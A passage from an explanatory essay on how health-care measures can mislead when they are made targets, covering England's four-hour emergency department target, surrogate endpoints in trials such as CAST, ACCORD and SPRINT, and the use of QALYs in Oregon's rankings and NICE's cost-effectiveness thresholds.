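Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Deaths within a year fell by only 3%. This is consistent with most of the benefit lasting, because many more patients die within a year than within a month, so a similar number of prevented deaths is a smaller proportion of the total. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 people survived for at least 30 days in 2012–13 because of the target. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, counting deaths within a year, estimates that the target saved around 15,000 people.

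### Why shorter waits get the credit

The target changed both waits and admissions, and either change could have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues separated the two effects by looking for groups of patients in which only one had changed much.

They first compared 36 diagnoses. The target shortened waits most for the most serious conditions but did not raise admissions more for them than for others. Deaths also fell most for these conditions, as expected if shorter waits were responsible.

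They then compared days when the wards were quiet with days when they were crowded. On crowded days, emergency doctors were less able to stop the clock by admitting someone, and the target raised admissions much less. Its effect on waits was about the same as on quiet days, and so was the fall in deaths. This suggests that the additional admissions weren't what saved lives, since deaths would then have fallen less on crowded days.

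The causes of death support the same conclusion. Deaths from stroke and related conditions fell most, and deaths from lung and heart disease also fell. Deaths from cancer, where an hour in the emergency department should make little difference, did not change significantly. About half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner. Most of the rest came from finishing it faster, which also meant that admitted patients saw a specialist earlier.

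This is good evidence, although Gruber and colleagues call it suggestive rather than proof. The effect is large enough to warrant some caution, because only about a third of the affected patients crossed the line, and cutting an hour from their waits seems a small change to prevent one death in seven. The effect is more plausible if most of the preventable deaths are from conditions such as stroke and sepsis, in which an hour can matter a lot.

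The estimate also assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were no healthier than those who stayed past four hours. Surgeons in New York could see which patients were riskier than their records showed, and emergency doctors presumably can too. If they had hurried the healthier patients, the target would appear to prevent deaths that were never likely. The available evidence suggests they did not. The hurried patients had, if anything, slightly worse medical histories and about the same predicted risk of death. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients nearing the deadline in any hour.

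The method also makes a more troubling assumption, that the target did not affect patients who stayed well past the deadline, and uses those patients to estimate what would have happened to the others. If staff neglected patients once they had missed the deadline, the study would not detect that harm. It would also exaggerate the benefit to everyone else, because it would be comparing them with people whom the target had made worse off. This probably mattered little in 2011–13, when hospitals dealt with about 95% of patients in time.

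### Distorted decisions that saved lives

Some doctors admitted patients who did not need a bed, which is the kind of distortion Campbell predicted. But we can't show that a distortion is harmful without knowing how good the decisions were before. Without a deadline, emergency departments apparently let some patients wait dangerously long. Gruber and colleagues could not tell whether doctors gave too little weight to their patients' interests or did not know how much speed mattered.

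The crudeness of the target may even have helped. A stroke or a blood infection can be hard to recognize at first, and a rule that speeds up care for everyone includes patients whose illness hasn't been identified yet. When the government considered replacing the four-hour target with faster treatment for a list of serious conditions, the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned that these undiagnosed patients could lose out and that hospitals might manipulate diagnoses to meet the new target. A measure that looks closer to the real goal can therefore be a worse target if it depends on a judgment that staff often get wrong or have a reason to distort.

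Unlike many targets, the four-hour target was hard to meet honestly without doing something useful. Drilling pupils in a test's format teaches them nothing of value, but a hospital that shortens a stroke patient's wait helps that patient, even if it does so only to meet the target. The main exception was admitting patients needlessly. Even with those admissions, on the study's figures, the policy's cost per additional year of life was roughly what the health service accepts for other treatments.

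None of this shows that four hours was the best limit. The study estimates what would happen without the deadline if the staff and software stayed the same, so it provides little evidence about other deadlines or about what hospitals were like before 2004.

### Twelve-hour waits

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (September 2026) that English hospitals last met the 95% standard in 2013–14. They dealt with only 70.8% of patients within four hours in 2022–23 and 74.9% in 2025–26. The share of patients who spent twelve hours or more in a major or specialist department has risen from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10%. The watchdog estimates from unvalidated data that more than 500,000 waits in 2025 lasted over 24 hours.

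A cut-off could produce this pattern, because speeding up care for a patient who has already waited five hours does not improve the four-hour figure, however ill the patient is.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. Twelve-hour waits had already reached 10.4% by March 2023, so most of the increase came while four-hour performance was also falling sharply. That looks more like overwhelmed hospitals than hospitals favoring one group of patients over another. The years since fit a cut-off effect better, because the four-hour figure has risen by about four percentage points while the share waiting twelve hours has barely changed.

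Even that rise is partly due to a change in the mix of patients. Urgent treatment centers for minor injuries deal with nearly all their patients within four hours, and they now see a larger share of the total. Based on the attendance figures in the report, this shift accounts for about one of the four points. In the major departments, which treat the most serious cases, the share of patients dealt with within four hours rose from 56.7% to 60.9%.

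A shortage of beds could explain the rest without anyone favoring the easier cases. England has about 103,000 general hospital beds, slightly fewer than in 2011–12, but 4.8 million patients a year now need admission from emergency departments, up from 3.7 million. Hospitals fill 92% of their beds on average, up from 87%. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave accounted for 14.7% of the days spent in hospital beds. With more doctors and nurses, a department can treat a broken wrist sooner, but a patient who needs a ward bed has to wait until another patient leaves. The four-hour figure would then improve while the longest waits did not change.

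The health service itself estimates that with 115,000 to 120,000 beds, hospitals might meet the 95% standard again at current demand, which suggests that beds matter a great deal. Both explanations can be true, because a shortage forces staff to choose whom to help first, and a deadline gives them a reason to choose the patient who can still meet it.

Separate figures for patients who did and did not need a bed would help to tell the two explanations apart. If a shortage of beds is the problem, the very long waits should be mostly among patients waiting for admission. If staff lose interest in anyone who has missed the four-hour deadline, patients who only need treatment before going home should also wait much longer once they have passed it.

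In 2025, the health service set a numerical limit on twelve-hour waits for the first time, at 10% of patients. The National Audit Office reports that it met this limit in 2025–26. A second deadline gives staff a reason to attend to people who have missed the first, but it can't add beds. Wales already expects hospitals to see every patient within twelve hours, but Audit Wales, the country's public auditor, reports that major departments managed this for only 85% between April 2025 and March 2026. If the new English limit changes how staff behave, departures should start to bunch just before the twelfth hour.

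## Clinical markers that improve while patients do not

A better blood test result may not help a patient at all. Patients care about how they feel, what they can do and how long they live. Trials can take years to show an effect on these outcomes, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or sign measured in place of the outcome itself. They might measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes, or check whether tumors have shrunk instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer.

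*Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement*, a 2026 review of how European agencies assess gene and cell therapies, explains that surrogates are popular because they give results sooner and allow smaller trials, which matters for rare diseases. Waiting for long-term results can also put patients at risk when a disease is deadly.

A marker can predict health without being part of how a treatment improves health. If doctors choose treatments to improve such a marker, test results can improve while patients get worse, even if nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a causal Goodhart failure.

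### How a marker can mislead

Sometimes the marker and the illness have a common cause. Smoking stains people's fingers and gives them lung cancer, so stained fingers predict cancer, but scrubbing them does not prevent it.

A treatment can also harm patients through an effect that the marker does not measure. Suppose a drug improves patients' cholesterol and so prevents 20 deaths, but also causes blood clots that kill 30 people. The cholesterol results are accurate and cholesterol matters, but the drug kills ten more people than it saves. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, a 2025 review, lists several treatments that improved a marker but made the outcome worse. Hormone therapy after menopause improved women's blood fats but raised their rate of heart attacks, and fluoride made bones denser but led to more fractures.

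In other cases, the marker reflects only part of a treatment's effect. A British trial that began in 1977 compared treatments for people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Hoogwerf (2008), in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, reports that yearly deaths per 1,000 obese patients were 13.5 on the drug metformin, 18.9 on insulin or other drugs, and 20.6 on conventional treatment, which was based on diet. Yet the drugs controlled blood sugar about equally well, according to Hayward (2007), in *All-or-Nothing Treatment Targets Make Bad Performance Measures*. Much of metformin's benefit therefore seems to have come from effects that blood sugar does not reflect. Krumholz and Lee (2008), in *Redefining Quality*, concluded more generally that both the level of a risk factor and how doctors reach it matter to patients.

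### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which sometimes turn into a fatal rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this in heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour.

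The researchers randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so by that marker, treatment worked for everyone in the trial. They gave encainide to 432 patients, flecainide to 323, and a placebo to 743. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
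|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs raised the death rate from 3.5% to 8.3%, and the researchers could not explain how. Non-fatal heart attacks and rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs may have made such events deadlier rather than more frequent. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from the early 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. The researchers went on to test a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that trial too because more patients were dying on it.

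CAST does not show that extra beats are harmless, since a safer way to suppress them might still save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticizes doctors for applying the result to patients with heart conditions that the trial did not cover.

Philosophers often cite the case as a reason to trust trials over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an objection by Holman, who blames the drug industry's influence over the research and thinks the case is weak evidence about mechanistic reasoning in general. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that can sell a drug because it improves a marker has little reason to pay for a trial that measures deaths.

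### Blood sugar pushed toward normal

Doctors monitor diabetes with a blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. People with higher HbA1c have more heart disease, which suggested that lowering it would protect them. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller et al., 2008) reports on the ACCORD trial, which tested this in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes, a high risk of heart disease and a median HbA1c of 8.1%. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in half of them and between 7% and 7.9% in the other half.

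Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c as intended. Within a year, the median was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, about one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years.

More people died in the intensive group, although the correlation between HbA1c and death would have predicted fewer deaths. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that among people in the trial, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 20% higher risk of death. HbA1c was 1.1 points lower in the intensive group. If lowering it had reduced deaths in line with that correlation, about 166 people in the intensive group would have died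 instead of 257.

Even a count of heart attacks would have been misleading. Hoogwerf, one of the trial's investigators, reports that 186 people in the intensive group had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 235 in the standard group. But 135 people in the intensive group died of heart disease or stroke, compared with 94 in the standard group.

Nobody has established why more people died. The main suspects are:

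- **Dangerously low blood sugar.** *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports severe episodes in 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 review, still treats this as the accepted explanation. But the investigators examined each death and found no significant link to low blood sugar in the intensive group.
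- **The drugs, or the weight people gained on them.** Doctors prescribed rosiglitazone, which some studies had linked to heart attacks, to 91% of the intensive group and 58% of the standard group. The early analyses did not implicate it, any other drug or combination, or weight gain.
- **The strain of trying to reach the target.** Patients had complicated regimens and frequent appointments, and staff often told them that good results were still too high. The trial did not measure stress.
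- **Chance.** The difference in deaths was only just statistically significant, and two similar trials, ADVANCE and VADT, found no significant difference.

Riddle and colleagues found that the excess deaths were concentrated among people in the intensive group whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite the treatment. Those who got below 7% seemed to do no worse than people on standard treatment, so low average blood sugar is unlikely to have caused the excess deaths. Doctors may have kept adding drugs for the patients who responded least, or these patients may have been sicker in ways that also made their diabetes hard to control. The analysis cannot separate these explanations because the researchers randomized people to a target, not to the HbA1c they reached.

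The surviving patients went back to their own doctors' care. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found that, about nine years after the trial began, the two groups no longer differed significantly in total deaths, although deaths from heart disease and stroke were still 20% more common in the intensive group.

### The 7% measure

By the time ACCORD ended, low HbA1c was already a target for American health plans. In 2006, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which publishes quality measures for the plans, began measuring the share of diabetic members with HbA1c below 7%. Hayward reports that an expert panel had unanimously rejected this measure, that almost no one who voted for it knew about the rejection, and that drug companies had paid for a national campaign in its favor.

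A year before the ACCORD results, Hayward published an objection that was partly about the cut-off. A health plan could count many more patients as successes by giving expensive new drugs to those just above the cut-off, at 7.2%. Bringing patients down from 9% to 7.5% would do them more good but earn the plan no credit. He also warned that the measure would encourage doctors to overtreat mild disease with drugs whose long-term safety nobody had tested.

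Officials were slow to abandon the 7% target. In the United Kingdom, where family doctors earn payments for meeting quality targets, the strictest HbA1c target rose from 7% to 7.5% in 2011. Brown, in *Will changes to QOF affect diabetes care?*, attributes the change to ACCORD and to a study of patient records in which people with HbA1c around 7.5% had the lowest death rate. In the United States, NCQA restricted the 7% measure to people under 65 without heart disease or certain other serious conditions. NCQA's *Proposed Retirement for HEDIS Comprehensive Diabetes Care (CDC)—Medical Attention for Nephropathy* (2020) lists the removal of the 7% measure, fourteen years after its adoption. NCQA kept measures of how many patients were below 8% and how many were above 9%.

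The case for relaxing blood sugar targets was weaker than it looks. Hoogwerf argued that organizations should not yet change their targets, since none had recommended one as low as the 6% tested in ACCORD. The British records study, like the correlations that first made low targets attractive, does not establish cause. Some people have low blood sugar because they are frail and eat little, so a high death rate among them does not show that lowering blood sugar is dangerous. Tight control in newly diagnosed patients also reduces damage to small blood vessels, including those in the eyes and kidneys, a benefit that a count of deaths would miss.

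But Hayward's argument does not depend on ACCORD. Even if 7% is a sensible aim for many patients, a measure that counts everyone above it as a failure rewards doctors for pursuing it in patients who are unlikely to benefit. Older patients, for instance, may not live long enough to gain much.

Like HbA1c, blood sugar in critically ill patients became a target too early. Esposito, Selker and Salem describe how American quality measures encouraged hospitals to control it tightly years before large trials showed that this was a mistake.

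### A blood-pressure target that saved lives

Blood pressure has a much better record. The SPRINT trial, reported by Wright, Williamson and colleagues (2015), enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over with raised blood pressure and a high risk of heart disease, but without diabetes or a previous stroke. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) below 120 in half the patients and below 140 in the rest. After a year, the averages were 121.4 and 136.2. Patients with the lower target took 2.8 blood-pressure drugs on average, one more than the others.

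This time, patients benefited when doctors lowered the marker. The intensive group had 155 deaths and the standard group had 210, so treating 90 people intensively for just over three years prevented about one death. Heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and related events also fell by a quarter overall, but fainting, very low blood pressure and sudden kidney damage were more common with the lower target.

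The researchers stopped the trial early because the results were so good, and stopping then tends to exaggerate a benefit. The final figures in Empendium's *Publications of the Week, July 28* are only slightly less favorable, with a 25% reduction in the death rate instead of 27%.

Blood pressure may not be an equally good marker for everyone. ACCORD had tested the same two blood-pressure targets as SPRINT in 4,733 of its diabetic patients. The lower target reduced strokes but not the combined rate of strokes and major heart problems. People with diabetes may respond differently, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit like the one in SPRINT, which had twice as many patients.

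A clinic that adopted the SPRINT target would also need to measure blood pressure the way SPRINT did. SPRINT staff let patients rest for five minutes, then averaged three readings from an automatic device. Hurried readings are often higher, so a clinic that used them could give patients more drugs than SPRINT did. A clinic that earned a bonus for each patient below 120 could also repeat the test until one reading was low enough.

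### Testing a surrogate

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for planning trials, recommends that researchers check two associations before relying on a surrogate marker. Individual patients with better marker readings should have better outcomes, and comparisons across trials should show that treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more.

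The trial-level test needs several trials that recorded both the marker and the outcome. The table gives invented results for three drugs, one set for a good surrogate and one for a bad one.

| Drug | Improvement in the marker | Deaths prevented per 1,000, good surrogate | Deaths prevented per 1,000, bad surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 4 | 9 |
| B | 10 points | 8 | −6 |
| C | 20 points | 16 | 1 |

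Someone who knew only that a fourth drug improved the good surrogate by 15 points could predict that it would prevent about 12 deaths. If the drug had improved the bad surrogate instead, they could predict almost nothing about its effect on deaths, even if patients with better readings always lived longer.

In the ACCORD trial, people with lower HbA1c readings were less likely to die, but the treatment that lowered readings more led to more deaths. Systolic blood pressure is a better surrogate, and the guidelines cite it as one supported by a combined analysis of many randomized trials. Even this support may not extend to a new type of drug, which could have a harmful side effect that older drugs lacked.

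Agencies that decide which drugs to approve or pay for often lack evidence that a surrogate, a marker used in place of a final outcome such as survival, predicts that outcome. A 2025 review, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, examined cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Of the 37 surrogates in these appraisals, only six had a reported strength of association with the final outcome, and three of those came from a single appraisal. The evidence in that appraisal included a finding that patients whose cancer had disappeared after treatment died at about half the rate of the others. This individual-level association could arise simply because less aggressive cancers are easier to treat and slower to kill.

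Some of the other 31 surrogates may have good evidence that the appraisals left out, so six out of 37 is not a pass rate. The rules do not make it easy to tell whether they do. Another 2025 review, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, looked at agencies in six European countries. Those in Britain, France, Germany and Spain all require scientific validation of surrogates, but only the German and British agencies specify what that validation should consist of.

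*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a study of cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2008 and 2012. The agency based 67% of the approvals on a surrogate. After a median of about four and a half years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved this way either had failed to show a survival benefit or had an unknown effect on survival. Some of the drugs with unknown effects may work well, and a drug can be worth taking because it relieves symptoms. But the agency requires companies to keep looking for a benefit only when it grants accelerated approval. When it grants regular approval based on a surrogate, nobody may ever find out whether the drug benefits patients.

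## QALYs as the quantity to maximize

Surrogate endpoints stand in for how long and how well patients live. Health economists try to measure both directly and combine them in one unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health. Because the unit is the same for every disease, officials can use it to compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement, and a health service can try to produce as many QALYs as its budget allows.

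### How a QALY is built

The first step in calculating QALYs is a questionnaire. NICE, the English advisory body, uses one called EQ-5D, in which patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* explains that the older version allows three answers in each area, and that many people with minor difficulties choose "no problems". NICE is replacing it with a version that allows five, which raises the number of possible health states from 243 to 3,125.

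The answers describe a patient's health but do not value it. Researchers get the values by interviewing members of the public. In the usual method, time trade-off, the interviewer describes ten years in some state of poor health and asks how many years in full health would be just as good. An answer of seven gives that state a weight of 0.7. A statistical model then estimates weights for the states that nobody valued directly. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, and a few states fall below 0 because people judged them worse than death.

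The last step is to multiply the weight by the number of years. A treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 QALYs. If it costs £50,000 more than existing care, the cost per QALY is £25,000. NICE also discounts future costs and benefits, normally by 3.5% a year. That reduces the gain to about 1.7 QALYs and, if the health service pays at the start, raises the cost per QALY to roughly £30,000. The discount rate alone could therefore determine whether NICE recommends the treatment.

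QALYs only partly measure an objective good. How long someone lives is a matter of fact, but the weights for quality of life are averages of the public's preferences, not the patient's own. Someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair gets the same weight as someone equally disabled who hates it. The weights can also change when patients' health does not. British researchers collected the current ones in the early 1990s, and the public may now care more about mental health. If so, a drug for depression will produce more QALYs under new weights for the same recovery.

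### Oregon's first list

In 1990, officials in Oregon tried to rank medical treatments in roughly this way. The state planned to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people, to many more residents and pay for it by dropping low-priority treatments. A commission ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost and benefit, using quality weights drawn partly from a telephone survey of Oregonians.

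The draft list ranked splints for a painful jaw joint just above surgery for appendicitis, which can be fatal. David Hadorn, a physician, published the figures behind the ranking in 1991. A splint cost about $99 and raised a patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.16 for five years, a gain of 0.8 QALYs. An appendectomy cost $5,744 and raised the weight by 0.97 for 48 years, a gain of 46.6 QALYs. Both treatments therefore cost about $123 per QALY. The state could buy 58 splints for the price of one appendectomy, and together they would produce about as many QALYs as saving one appendicitis patient's life.

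Hadorn thought the list offended people because they feel a duty to rescue anyone whose life is in danger, which a sum of QALYs leaves out. David Eddy, another physician, put more of the blame on the commission's crude data. Better data would surely have changed many rankings, but would not have removed the problem Hadorn raised, because in any formula that adds benefits together, enough small benefits will outweigh saving a life.

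The commission then sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health at the top, and moved individual treatments by hand where the order still looked wrong. Cost now had little influence on the order. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve this version too, because it thought the survey weights undervalued the lives of disabled people. Oregon dropped the survey data, and the program began in 1994.

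The first list's problems were visible as soon as officials printed it, before hospitals, drug companies or anyone else had time to game it.

### Ten years that count as six

Suppose two people each need a treatment that would give them ten more years of life. One would live those years in full health, and the other would live them with a disability that gives each year a quality weight of 0.6. The treatment adds 10 QALYs for the first person and 6 for the second. At £25,000 per QALY, a health service would pay up to £250,000 to save the first and £150,000 to save the second, although the second may want to live just as much.

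Defenders of QALYs reply that agencies such as NICE do not choose between individuals. They assess a treatment for everyone with a given condition, so a disabled patient with pneumonia gets the same antibiotics as anyone else. This reply works when the disability is unrelated to the condition being treated, but not when the life-threatening condition also causes the disability, as muscular dystrophy does, because then all the patients who might live longer have a lower quality weight.

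Another reply is that a low weight can work in disabled people's favor. A treatment that cured the second person's disability for ten years would add 4 QALYs, because the weight would rise from 0.6 to 1. If officials set the weight at 1 to make the person's life count equally, the cure would add nothing. People who live with a disability often rate it less harshly than the public does. If officials used their rating, say 0.8, ten extra years of life would be worth 8 QALYs and a ten-year cure only 2. The two values always add up to 10, so a higher weight makes extending the person's life count for more and curing the disability count for less.

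One response is to value added years of life separately from improvements in quality of life. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American nonprofit that assesses drug prices, publishes a second measure alongside the QALY that does this. It gives every added year the same weight, whether or not the patient is disabled, and still credits improvements in the years the patient would have lived anyway. The drawback is that a drug that adds ten years in severe pain scores as well as one that adds ten comfortable years.

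American law reflects much of the disability objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays for. The ban also covers similar measures that discount a life because of disability. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials who negotiate Medicare drug prices may not use evidence in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. A 2024 federal rule applied a similar principle to organizations that receive federal health funds, including most hospitals.

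Under these limits, researchers can still calculate QALYs and private insurers can consult them. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a broader ban on using QALYs in federal health programs, but the Senate never voted on it.

### When a price per QALY decides a sale

In September 2026 NICE provisionally rejected lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV. *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (Bone, 2026) reports that NICE accepted that the injection reduces the risk of infection more than tablets do but judged it poor value. A company in this position needs a lower cost per QALY, so it can cut the price or change the analysis, which in many countries the company itself has to supply.

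A company rarely needs to falsify anything to make its drug look cost-effective. Suppose a drug costs £60,000 more per patient than existing care and raises patients' quality-of-life weights by 0.2 in a two-year trial. If the benefit lasts 12 years, each patient gains 2.4 QALYs, at £25,000 per QALY. If it lasts only five years, each patient gains one QALY, at £60,000. The trial ended too early to show which is right, so the company has to assume a duration, and it can find experts who sincerely believe the benefit lasts 12 years.

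Companies that pay for analyses tend to get lower cost-per-QALY figures. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell et al., 2006) reviewed 494 studies published up to 2001. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 analyses published up to 2021, of which companies had funded 2,437. For each threshold, the table shows how much higher the odds of a result below it were in company-funded studies, after adjustment for other features of the studies.

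| Cost per QALY below | Bell and colleagues | Xie and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.1 times | Not tested |
| $50,000 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| $100,000 | 3.3 times | 3.0 times |
| $150,000 | Not tested | 3.3 times |

In Xie and Zhou's data, 78.1% of company-funded analyses reported a cost below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65.4% of the others. The odds were nearly twice as high for company-funded analyses, but the probability was much less than twice as high. Among treatments that were both more effective and more expensive than the alternative, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in company-funded analyses. A difference of that size would lower a cost of $60,000 per QALY to about $40,000, which is below a $50,000 threshold.

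Gaming may not explain all of this. Companies may pay for analyses mainly when they expect a product to do well, and leave disappointing results unpublished. They may also set prices with the threshold in mind, in which case a low figure reflects a real saving. Xie and Zhou adjusted for disease, treatment type and study design, but could not check whether each analysis had compared the product with a suitable alternative.

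Their most telling result is that the gap appeared in analyses based on models but was not significant in those that each used data from a single trial. Modelers have more choices to make than trial analysts because they select among many sources and have to project far into the future. If the gap arose only because companies had better products, we would expect it in both kinds of analysis. But there are fewer trial-based analyses, so a real gap among them would be harder to detect.

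Comparisons of the same drugs support this. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) cites evidence that manufacturers' submissions to NICE gave significantly lower costs per QALY than academic assessments did. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of studies of cholesterol drugs, found that every company-funded study favored the sponsor's own statin, including in comparisons with rival statins. If two companies' studies each find their own statin better value than the other's for the same patients at the same prices, at least one study must be wrong.

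NICE's main protection is having independent academic groups check the companies' models. A group receives the working model, corrects errors, tries other assumptions and reports how the cost per QALY changes. In the example above, it could show the committee the result if the benefit fades after five years. Testing the model this way is more useful than grading a study's methods, since Xie and Zhou found the gap among well-rated studies too. But the group usually starts from a model that the company designed, and if the trial lasted two years, the group has no trial data for the tenth year either. Many poorer countries have no such groups and rely on published analyses.

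The evidence that QALYs leave something out is stronger than the evidence that companies game them. The disability result follows from the arithmetic, and officials in Oregon rejected their own ranking when they saw what it implied. In both cases the formula conflicts with what many people believe about fairness and rescue, though those beliefs could be mistaken. Company funding is clearly associated with lower costs per QALY, but nobody knows how much of the 33% gap comes from tuned models, or how much the tuning has harmed patients' health.

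### Extra weight for the sickest

For more than twenty years NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*, committees normally recommended a medicine that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and did not consider one above £30,000 cost-effective. Between the two figures, they also considered factors such as how uncertain the evidence was and whether the medicine was innovative.

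NICE has made several exceptions. In 2009 it introduced a premium that let committees accept about £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extended life by at least three months in patients who would otherwise live less than two years. In 2022 it replaced the premium with severity weights, which depend on how much healthy life a disease takes away. Someone who could expect 10 more QALYs without a disease but only one with it loses 90% of them. NICE multiplies each QALY gained by 1.2 for a loss of 85% to 95%, and by 1.7 for a greater loss. With the 1.7 weight, a drug that costs £51,000 per QALY counts as costing £30,000. Patients can also qualify based on the absolute number of QALYs they lose. NICE says it has a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases.

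These exceptions can be read as repairs or as concessions to public pressure. Oregon's appendicitis ranking offended people because the formula gave no priority to those in most danger, and a severity weight gives them some. The end-of-life premium in particular can be read as a concession, since it followed angry campaigns over cancer drugs that NICE had turned down. Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes surveyed 4,118 British adults and reported in 2013 that people supported priority for severe disease but not a premium for the end of life. On that evidence, the 2022 severity weights seem more like a repair than the premium they replaced.

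Correcting a measure can create a new way to game it. If a company's patients lose 84% of their expected QALYs, the company has a reason to find a model in which they lose 85%, because reaching that threshold would raise the assessed value of its drug by a fifth.

### What the money would have bought

Money the health service spends on a new drug could have paid for other care, so the threshold should depend on how much health that other care produces. If existing services produce one QALY for every £15,000 spent, funding a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY loses two QALYs elsewhere for each one gained.

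In *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (2015), Claxton, Martin and colleagues estimated this figure for England. They compared death rates across local health authorities that spent different amounts on each type of disease, then converted the results into QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY for 2008, and they put the probability that the true figure was below £20,000 at 89%. NICE's upper limit of £30,000 was more than twice the central estimate.

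The conversion is the weaker step, because death records do not show how much pain or disability a service relieves. A critique from the Office of Health Economics, a research organization founded by the drug industry's trade association, disputed the £12,936 but accepted that the threshold should equal the amount of spending that produces one QALY elsewhere. Later estimates from York, where Claxton works, have mostly been no higher than £12,936. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives their range as £5,000 to £15,000.

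Whether the drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 improved health overall depends on how much it is assumed to cost to produce a QALY elsewhere. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, cite a study that assumed £15,000 and found that the drugs added 3.75 million healthy years of life, while the same money could have produced five million elsewhere. At £20,000 the gain and the loss would be equal, and at £30,000 the drugs would have added more healthy years than the money could have produced elsewhere. The University of York reported that Beth Woods, one of the study's researchers, called for a reform of drug pricing.

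The result may also undervalue drugs, because most become much cheaper after their patents expire, while patients continue to benefit. An early payment that looks wasteful over ten years may look better over forty, although other uses of the money might also have benefited later patients.

### The threshold rises

On December 1, 2025, the British government announced that NICE's standard range would rise to £25,000–£35,000. The new range, now in force, was part of a trade deal in which the United States agreed not to put tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. Britain also promised to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income by 2036.

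OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* welcomed the increase as a step in the right direction, because thresholds should change with the health system and this one had stayed the same for two decades. Inflation had greatly reduced what £30,000 was worth, which is the argument for calling the increase a repair. But a threshold that should reflect what other care produces need not rise with prices, and if the York estimates are even roughly right, £30,000 was already too high.

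The increase also doesn't account for anything that QALYs leave out. Disabled people's extra years still count for less, and severe illness gets the same multipliers as before. The health service just pays more for each QALY. Suppose a drug adds 2 QALYs and NICE would have recommended it anyway. The company could charge £60,000 more than existing care costs under the old upper limit, and it can charge £70,000 more under the new one. Patients gain nothing from the additional £10,000, which could have produced two-thirds of a QALY elsewhere at £15,000 per QALY.

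Many drugs fit this description. NICE already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects higher thresholds to add only three to five. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports a more encouraging industry estimate based on early data. That estimate leaves out patients who lose care elsewhere.

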